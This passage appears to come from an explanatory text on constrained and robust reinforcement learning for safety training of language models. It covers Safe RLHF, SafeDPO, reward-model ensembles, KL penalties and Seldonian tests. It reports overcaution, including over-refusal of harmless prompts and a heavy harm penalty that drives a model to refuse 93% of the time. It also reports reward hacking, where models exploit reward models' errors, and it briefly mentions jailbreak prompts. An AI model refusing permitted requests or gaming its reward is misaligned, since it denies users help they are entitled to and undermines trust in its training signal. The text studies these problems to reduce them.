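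A designer can therefore choose CVaR for either of two reasons. They may trust the probabilities and care especially about the worst 5% of trips, or they may care only about the mean but suspect that a wreck is up to 20 times more likely than estimated. The calculation is the same, but in the second case the designer should base the factor on evidence about the model's errors. If records suggest that estimated wreck rates are rarely wrong by more than a factor of 2, CVaR at 50% gives enough protection.

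A designer with both concerns needs a larger factor. If the slow road's wreck rate might be twice the estimate, its CVaR at 5% might be 20 instead of 10. To cover this possibility, the designer needs a factor of 2 × 20 = 40, which corresponds to CVaR at 2.5%.

CVaR also covers only some kinds of model error. Multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero, so CVaR can't guard against a wreck in the alley if the model gives it no chance of happening. It also doesn't allow for a wreck that costs more than the estimate. The exponential risk measure has a similar interpretation, except that the adversary can choose any probabilities for outcomes that are possible under the model, subject to a penalty that grows as they move away from the model's probabilities.

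The equivalence is harder to use when a run has many steps. For CVaR over a whole trip, the factor of 20 limits the adversary's combined changes across all steps, so what it can do at one step depends on what it did earlier. The set is therefore not rectangular, and the robust Bellman update doesn't apply. Allowing a factor of up to 20 at every step makes the set rectangular, but it gives the dynamic CVaR, which was so high in the roadblock example. There, the adversary can make both the roadblock and the wreck more likely, which raises the overall chance of a wreck from 0.4% to 80%, a factor of 200.

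### Doubt about the objective

An uncertainty set can also contain different rewards. Grand-Clément shows that uncertainty about rewards is mathematically easier to handle than uncertainty about what happens next, because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each step. The best policy may still have to randomise. For example, a parcel might belong at one of two addresses, with a robot earning a point only if it delivers to the right one. Always choosing the same address guarantees nothing, but tossing a coin guarantees an average of half a point.

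Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a limit on cost is a special case of this kind of robustness. The adversary chooses the penalty weight λ instead of a reward:

maximise over π:  the minimum over λ from 0 to Λ of  [ R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d) ]

The bracket is the Lagrangian used in primal-dual training. The adversary chooses Λ for a policy over the limit and 0 for one under it, so every policy gets the same score as under the excess penalty with weight Λ. The robust problem has the same solution as the constrained one if some policy is strictly under the limit and the range of weights includes the correct multiplier. For the delivery robot with a limit of 2, that multiplier is 1.43.

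Liu and colleagues also let the reward depend on overall patterns of behaviour, such as how widely a system explores. Their first algorithm takes several steps to find the worst objective in the set for the current policy, then takes one step to improve the policy against it. They prove that it approaches a policy that no small change can improve, although a better one may exist. When the worst objective is too hard to find reliably, this algorithm can cycle instead of converging. A second algorithm prevents this by penalising large changes to the policy or the objective. Their experiments, which included safety training for a language model, tested whether the algorithms converged as the theory predicts.

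### Treating the written reward as evidence

The designer may not know which other rewards to put in the set. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), infer them from the reward that the designer wrote and the environment the designer wrote it for. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in that environment:

P(written reward, given true reward) ∝ e^(βT)

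T is the average true reward that a robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. If two possible rewards would produce the same behaviour in the training environment, the robot should treat them as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

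In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and forgets that it might meet lava. Suppose the true effect of crossing lava is −10, 0 or 10 points. The training environment has no lava, so all three values are equally likely. The robot later chooses between a shortcut across lava, worth 5 points apart from the lava's effect, and a detour worth 3. The shortcut's true score could be −5, 5 or 15, which averages 5, so a robot that maximised the average would still take the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, so uncertainty about the reward protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously.

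Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In one simple version, the robot had a direct indicator for each type of ground. In another, it had two sensors whose readings differed only for lava, which one classed as the target and the other as grass. In both versions, the robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the written reward literally. In the two-sensor version, it headed for the target that both sensors classed as the target.

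In two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava and worked from 50 measurements of each patch of ground. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the ordinary types of ground, and the method still helped the robot avoid lava. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava patch as the target.

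The method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. The method can also fail if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. It needs a lot of computation too, because in principle the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward the designer might have written.

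*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same reasoning to find a reward's failures before the robot goes into use. The method searches for the test environment that would reveal most about the true reward and shows it to the designer, who revises the reward. It then updates its estimate of the true reward and chooses another environment.

He and Dragan tested the new system on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, with a reward made up of six weighted terms. Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, revised their rewards over four rounds. The environments came from the new system, from random selection or from a rule that favoured crowded roads. The researchers judged the results with seven tests for faults such as collisions and leaving the road, and the new system's environments led to the fewest faults on average. Some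 of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash. In other environments, the car narrowly avoided a collision, which none of the seven tests counted as a fault.

The approach needs a simulator that contains the situations where the reward fails. If no available environment contains lava, the system can't show lava to the designer.

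### Using several reward models

Language models usually train on a learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. Training too far leads to overoptimisation, where the language model finds responses that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

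Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises disagreement. Taking the lowest score is a robust objective whose uncertainty set contains five rewards. The following scores are invented to show how the three methods differ:

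| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The second response scores higher than the good one under the mean, but not under the two cautious methods. The third response scores highest under all three methods, because being cautious where the models disagree doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

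Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In one condition they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, since human raters often disagree. They first tested the ensembles by generating up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and picking the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation in this test, but taking the mean score did lead to it when the labels were noisy.

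When the language model was trained on the scores, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model's behaviour stopped it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which made the responses noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained language models. Accuracy on ordinary test data varied little among the 25, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time on two of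 the tasks.

Comparisons show only how much better one response is than another, so each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a given prompt. When scores are combined by taking the lowest, that score might come from the model with the lowest constant, regardless of the response's quality. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that keeps the scores for each pair centred near zero.

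They then picked the best of several summaries using a single reward model or an ensemble of five, and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the result to a summary from the original language model:

| Scored by | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The ensembles in the table used the mean score. Using the lowest score generally did worse than the other ways of combining the models, though it did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on this task. It can be too cautious because the lowest score may come from a different model for each response. If one model scores two responses 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4, the lowest scores average 0, even though each model's scores average 2. A rectangular set produced the same excess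 pessimism in the weather example.

No way of combining the scores corrects errors that all the models share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer details to get wrong. These changes occurred whether the training used the ensemble or one of its members.

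*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise warns that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors on the responses that training reaches. Training can move a language model far from the responses that people compared, to where all the reward models give the same wrong scores. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on uncertainty measures that also account for how far a response is from the human preference data.

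## Balancing helpfulness and harm in language models

RLHF contains a soft constraint even when nobody has added a term for harm. It keeps the language model close to a reference model, which developers make by fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The reward model usually learns from people's comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

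P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The language model's objective combines the reward model's score with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model write y in response to x. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. β is the penalty weight, so a response that the trained model is twice as likely to write as the reference model loses 0.69β points.

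### What the KL penalty does

The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt asks about something dangerous, and the reference model gives full instructions 50% of the time, a careful answer without the dangerous details 30% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time. If the reward model scores these invented responses 3, 2 and 0 for helpfulness, the best policies are:

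| Weight β | Full instructions | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 80.6% | 17.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it started, even when moving further away would increase the reward. The penalty limits how much the reward model's errors can change the language model, but it doesn't measure harm. In this example, even a very large β would only bring the share of dangerous answers back to the original 50%.

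*Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the KL penalty to a trust region, since both discourage large changes. A trust region limits only the size of each update, so many small updates can still move a policy far from where it started, whereas the KL penalty measures the policy's total distance from the reference model.

Developers apply the penalty in different ways. The standard method subtracts it from the reward, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, adds it to the training loss instead. One reason, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is that the standard method penalizes every token (a word or part of a word), and these penalties add up over the response. This may discourage long answers, which is a problem when developers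 want the model to reason at length.

Some recent training drops the penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a study of reasoning models, sets β to zero and cites earlier work that suggested performance could improve without the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a model may move far from its reference over thousands of training steps, so a penalty on that distance could hold back useful learning. The penalty can also be calculated incorrectly. In GRPO, the responses come from a slightly older version of the model, and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that the usual calculation of the penalty doesn't correct for this, so training doesn't, in general, follow the objective the developers intended.

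These arguments concern reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the final answer. They are weaker for harm, where training usually relies on a learned model that can overrate bad responses. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, a small KL penalty finally stopped overoptimisation.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) measured harm separately from helpfulness and set a limit on it. Seventy crowdworkers checked each response for 14 kinds of harm, such as violence, fraud and privacy violations, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk of any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

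Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made workers' judgements more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when a single ranking covered both.

Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. Their cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For each pair of responses, its training loss is

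−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ is the cost of the other. Each s is 1 for a response that the workers marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term pushes C₁ above C₂. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it. Rankings alone would not set a zero point, so a cost limit of zero would not separate harmful responses from safe ones.

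The original goal was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They used primal-dual training with a slightly different update for the multiplier:

new λ = λ · e^(αλ · (average cost − limit))

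The step size α controls how fast λ changes. The update multiplies λ by a positive number, so λ never becomes negative. Dai and colleagues also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ, which makes the weights on reward and cost add to 1.

Researchers started with the language model Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round, they also looked for prompts that drew harmful responses from the current model (red-teaming) and added those prompts to the training data. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model to Alpaca-7B in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

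The improvement came from the whole process, so it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed. A separate experiment compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

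### Could a fixed weight have worked?

The KL penalty makes fixed weights more reliable in theory. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that for any weight λ, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by

e^((r − λc)/β)

and rescales. There is exactly one such policy for each λ, and its average cost never rises as λ increases. The delivery robot had no such guarantee, because several policies tied at the critical weight. The KL penalty removes these ties, much as the entropy bonus did for Lu and colleagues.

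Suppose the full instructions in the earlier example have a cost of 2, the careful answer −1 and the refusal −2. With β = 1, the average cost is 0.34 at a weight of 0.5, 0 at a weight of about 0.64, and −0.71 at a weight of 1. If the limit on average cost is 0, a multiplier that settles at about 0.64 therefore leads to the same best policy as a weight fixed at that value.

Safe RLHF may have outperformed the seven fixed weights because the best value lay between two of them, or because changing the weight during training helped. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

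### What a limit on the average permits

The same example shows why it matters that a limit on the average replaces the limit on every response. All the trained policies below use β = 1.

| Policy | Full instructions | Careful answer | Refusal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Trained on reward only | 81% | 18% | 2% | 1.4 |
| Average cost limited to 0 | 36% | 54% | 9% | 0 |
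| Fixed weight of 5 | 0% | 7% | 93% | −1.9 |
| No harmful responses allowed | 0% | 92% | 8% | −1.1 |

The policy that meets the limit on average cost still gives dangerous instructions 36% of the time, because the negative costs of its other responses offset the cost of the dangerous ones. A stricter limit, such as the −3 that Dai and colleagues later used on their cost scale, allows less of this offsetting.

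A high weight on the harm penalty makes the model too cautious. The careful answer is already safe, but a refusal has an even lower harm score, so a weight of 5 makes the model refuse 93% of the time. Whenever harm scores can fall well below the safety threshold, training rewards unnecessary caution. If training instead excludes harmful responses without rewarding extra safety, the model mostly gives the careful answer.

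### The dispute over the cost model

Pandit and colleagues think Safe RLHF's main weakness is its cost model. They argue that comparing two responses can make a safe one look harmful. If both are safe but one is slightly riskier, the ranking term raises the riskier one's cost, possibly above zero.

K responses to a prompt give K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compare but only K safety labels, so the comparisons outnumber the labels by a factor of (K − 1)/2. With five responses, this factor is 2. If the safest response has a cost of −0.9, a slightly riskier one then ends up at about 0.1, on the harmful side.

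This calculation doesn't match the loss Dai and colleagues published. Their formula includes both safety labels in every comparison, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With equal numbers of each, the riskier response in the example would have a cost of −0.45 and stay on the safe side of the threshold. The comparisons still raise its cost, but it doesn't follow that they must push it over the threshold.

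Pandit and colleagues also tested the cost models directly on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF data:

| Cost model | Safe responses it recognised | Harmful responses it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

On these figures, Safe RLHF's cost model is right only 58% of the time, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% for their cost models. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but differences in the model, its training or the threshold could each explain it. One worked example by Pandit and colleagues puts the safer response where the more harmful one should go in the Safe RLHF formula. If their training code did the same, the ranking term would train the cost model to rank responses in the wrong order, though the example alone doesn't show that it did.

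The new cost model learns from safety labels without rankings. It was built by fine-tuning the last six layers of a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 examples, many of which used alarming words in a harmless way. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this response 0.80, which counts as harmful, while the new model scored it 0.05.

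The new cost is an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1, so a very safe refusal can't have a negative cost that offsets a harmful answer. If the estimates are accurate, an average cost of 0.05 means that about one response in twenty is harmful. But the labels count anything that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, and they don't distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

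### Testing the cost model and the penalty separately

For the language model itself, Pandit and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess average cost. They criticise Safe RLHF for limiting harm only on average, but their own penalty does the same. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained four models and had people judge the responses:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
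|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the penalty raised the share of safe responses by about 6 percentage points, and changing only the cost model raised it by about 11. Changing both raised it by almost 30. The fixed penalty therefore helped much more with the new cost model, perhaps because a penalty that applies only above a threshold needs a cost model that puts the threshold in the right place.

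The prompts came from the same collection, built by the researchers, as the new cost model's training examples, so the test favours that model. The new method's advantage was smaller in a larger human comparison on 1,172 prompts from that collection. People preferred its response for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, the figures were 602 and 503, with 67 ties.

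For 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around a model's training, the new cost model rated 106 of the new method's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. However, the new language model had been optimised against that same cost model during training.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu and colleagues, who applied spectral risk measures to language models, replace Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. It ranks the costs of the trained model's responses from best to worst, does the same for the reference model, and compares the two at each rank:

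average over all ranks of  max(0, reference cost − new cost)  ≥ κ

κ is the improvement the designer requires, and training adjusts a multiplier to reach it. The designer can also give some ranks more weight, for instance by counting only the worst responses, as CVaR does.

Despite the name, the formula doesn't require the new model to be at least as safe at every rank, because it ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's costs at four equally likely ranks are 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the new model's are −40, 0, 10 and 60. The improvements count as 40, 10, 10 and 0, which average 15. The new model would satisfy a requirement of 10 even though its worst responses have twice the cost of the reference model's. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on such reversals disappearing, which they expect to happen as training proceeds.

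The experiments covered seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with three training runs for each. The limit set for Safe RLHF required a similar improvement in average cost.

| Method | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% |
| Dominance, weight near one rank (VaR) | 88% |
| Dominance, worst ranks only (CVaR) | 97% |
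| Dominance, linearly rising weights | 94% |
| Dominance, three other rising weights | 96% each |

Five of the seven versions produced a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF. The other two varied most between runs. The CVaR version was safest, but it scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, which is a reasonable result for a method that optimizes only for the worst cases.

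The same cost model supplied the training signal and classified responses as safe or unsafe, so these figures could overstate the gains. The researchers ran a second test on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One of the versions with rising weights beat Safe RLHF on 30% of prompts, lost on 21% and tied on 49%. The equal-weight version won on 38% and lost on 40%. On unfamiliar prompts, comparing the whole distribution therefore seems to help somewhat only when bad responses get extra weight.

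### Training without separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model and a cost model before it can train the language model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids this by rearranging the formula for the best policy. Since that policy multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, the reward must equal

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt

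The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. This expression can therefore go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the language model can be trained to predict people's choices.

In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues use this idea twice. They first train a model for helpfulness, then use the result as the new reference model and train it for safety with a KL weight of β/λ. In theory, the order doesn't matter, because multiplying by e^(r/β) and then by e^(−λc/β) is the same as multiplying by both at once. In the earlier example, training for reward raises the share of full instructions from 50% to 81%, and training that policy for safety with λ = 0.64 lowers it to 36%, as in the table. Developers can use a different dataset for each step and check the model in between, but they still have to choose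 λ.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the stricter requirement that no response should be harmful. They treat the reward of a harmful response as minus infinity, which gives it zero probability under the best policy. To train towards this, they change the comparisons before running DPO:

1. If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
2. If the more helpful response is harmful and the other is safe, swap them so that the safe one wins.
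3. If both are harmful, discard the pair.

During training, an optional margin pushes safe responses further ahead of harmful ones. Margins from 0 to 20 all gave a high share of safe responses, but a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. The theory requires the reference model to have some chance of giving a safe response to every prompt, which is usually realistic because the model can refuse.

Without the swaps, a simpler version that only removed pairs with a harmful winner was much less safe. With them, about 97% of responses were safe according to a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, and 100% according to GPT-4. The guarantee of zero harmful responses applies to the theoretical best policy, which a real model trained on limited comparisons may not reach.

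Five people also rated responses to 100 questions, many of them unsafe:

| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with a much simpler procedure. Both models scored far lower on helpfulness than the reference model, but part of that drop is intentional, since the raters could count detailed help with a harmful request as helpful.

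### Setting the balance at the time of use

All these methods fix the balance during training, so a developer who wants a stricter limit may have to train again. Lagrangian reward augmentation, the method that Chittepu and colleagues propose in their work on fixed weights, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several responses to each prompt and picks the one with the highest score:

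r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

To set λ, the developer collects a small set of prompts and samples several responses to each from the unchanged model. The developer then estimates the average cost at a given λ by giving each response a weight of e^((r − λc)/β). Since the average cost falls as λ rises, the developer can find the λ that just meets the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The developer can later change the limit and repeat the short search.

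For a small Llama model, the search gave a λ of 0.6. Lower values broke the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness more than necessary. On 1,024 test prompts, the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the chosen responses as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The method has to generate several responses for each one it shows, and it can't pick a safe response if none is safe. If real users ask more dangerous questions than the prompts used to set λ, the average cost may also exceed the limit. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the search on random resamples of the prompts and choosing one of the higher values of λ, but they have not analysed how well this works.

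### Why the rankings disagree

Safe RLHF is the common point of comparison for these methods, but its own results vary widely between studies.

| Study | Prompts | Judge | Safe responses from Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Their evaluation set, after three rounds | People | 97.6% |
| Chittepu and colleagues | BeaverTails test set | Cost model | 93% |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmful prompts from XSTest | GPT-5.1 | 84.5% |
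| Pandit and colleagues | Their own collection | People | 64.0% |

The range of more than 30 percentage points is larger than most of the differences between methods within a study. The studies used different base models, prompts and judges, and some retrained Safe RLHF themselves, so their percentages can't be compared with each other. None compares Certifiable Safe RLHF, the dominance method and SafeDPO directly. All used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems.

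The choice of judge can also hide the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. When Chittepu and colleagues varied λ, scores from the separate reward and cost models changed clearly, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly moved. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges both qualities into a general impression of quality, and they prefer the separate models for measuring the trade-off. The changes may instead have been too slight for an outside reader to notice. Human ratings could help settle the question.

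### Measuring over-refusal

A model can look safe by refusing everything, so a test of harmful prompts needs a matching test of harmless ones. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Kim and colleagues counted full and partial refusals of the harmless prompts as over-refusals:

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
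|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| Stepwise alignment | 2.4% | 86% |
| Stepwise alignment with merged models | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Wachi and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for exaggerated caution. The table modestly supports this criticism, since both versions of their stepwise method refused fewer harmless prompts without being less safe. The differences are small, though, with Safe RLHF refusing eight of the 250 prompts and the two stepwise versions refusing six and three.

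SafeDPO was the only method with no harmful responses, but it refused 31 harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues think this follows from its stricter requirement, which may make the model cautious about anything that resembles a harmful request.

Whether SafeDPO strikes a better balance than Safe RLHF depends on what users ask. For 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them, these figures imply that replacing Safe RLHF with SafeDPO would prevent 155 harmful responses and add 92 unnecessary refusals. If the harmless prompts were 100 times as common, it would add 9,200 unnecessary refusals, or about 59 for each harmful response prevented. That could be worthwhile if the harmful responses were instructions for making a weapon, but not if they were mildly offensive jokes.

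XSTest deliberately collects difficult cases, so these rates don't estimate how often a model refuses ordinary requests. They also come from small research models, so they are weak evidence of over-refusal in commercial assistants.

### What developers have disclosed

Companies have published less about how they combine helpfulness and safety in their products. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, used separate scores for safety and helpfulness and a rule for switching between them. Dai and colleagues criticise having to adjust such combinations by hand, which makes it harder to adapt a model quickly to a new use.

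OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a different approach. Earlier safety training taught models to comply with requests they judged acceptable and refuse the rest. This works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a good or bad purpose. A question about how a poison affects the body might come from a nurse or a murderer, and the model usually can't tell which.

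Safe-completion training scores the response instead. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gives credit for direct help with the request or indirect help, such as a safer alternative. A model can therefore explain the symptoms of poisoning and when to seek treatment while leaving out how to give someone a fatal dose. In the invented example earlier, the reward would be higher for the careful answer than for either the full instructions or the refusal.

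OpenAI reports that the method made responses to dual-use prompts safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made models substantially more helpful. The evidence includes controlled experiments and a comparison of the released models GPT-5, which was trained with the method, and o3, which was not. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method because GPT-5 and o3 also differ in other ways.

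Scaling the penalty by severity addresses a weakness of methods that label every response as either safe or harmful. The developer still has to set the size of the penalties.

Some researchers would keep refusals but make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. Its own method changes what a model writes when it refuses, but not which requests it refuses. This could make an unnecessary refusal less frustrating, but the user would still not get the answer they asked for.

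## Testing whether the balance holds outside training

A policy can meet its limit on the training data and break it in use. Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained training has this weakness, but add that penalties share it because they rely on the same data. The designer therefore needs evidence from outside training.

### Measuring each cost on new data

The designer should first run the finished policy on data not used in training and record the reward and each cost separately, because a combined score can hide a bad trade-off. At a penalty weight of 1, the delivery robot scores 6 on the fast road and 4.5 on the slow road, so a designer who saw only the scores would prefer the fast road, even though its mean cost is eight times that of the slow road.

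New data matter because training favours policies that do well on the training data, and some of them do well only by luck. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues simulated a hiring tool that predicted applicants' ability from their CVs in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The tool overrated one group and underrated the other, so they penalised the gap. A penalty weight of about 4.9 kept the average gap below 0.1, but they could find that weight only by generating many fresh training sets, which a real employer couldn't do. Even with a large weight, a tool trained on little data could discriminate significantly against new applicants.

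They also simulated a person with type 1 diabetes, using a learned policy to set the insulin dose before each meal. The reward penalised low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A standard algorithm used past data to pick the policy with the best predicted reward. Despite the penalty, it often picked one that made low blood sugar more common, because it could not tell whether a policy was better or its predicted reward was too high by chance.

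### Seldonian tests

Thomas and colleagues proposed a class of algorithms that must pass a statistical test before they return a policy. They called them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The designer states a limit d and an acceptable chance of error δ, and the algorithm has to satisfy

P(cost of the returned policy ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability here concerns the data. If the designer repeated the whole process with many fresh data sets, at most a fraction δ of the attempts would return a policy that breaks the limit. A typical algorithm has four steps:

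1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's true average cost.
4. Return the candidate if this upper limit is at or below d. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

After the last outcome, the designer can keep the old policy or collect more data. In the diabetes simulation, the Seldonian algorithm changed the treatment only when there was strong evidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. It needed between one and five months of data to do this, and in 200 trials none of its changes made low blood sugar more common.

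Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the idea to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a reward model and a cost model much as Safe RLHF does, and then tests the language model on prompts it has not trained on. The upper limit comes from Student's t-test:

upper limit = average cost + t · s / √m

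Here m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.2 and s is 2. With 400 responses, the upper confidence limit is −0.2 + 1.65 × 2 / 20 = −0.04, so the model passes. With 100 responses and the same average, it is 0.13, so the model fails.

A model that only just meets the limit in training would often fail this test. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a stricter limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The multiple is larger for smaller training batches or a smaller test set.

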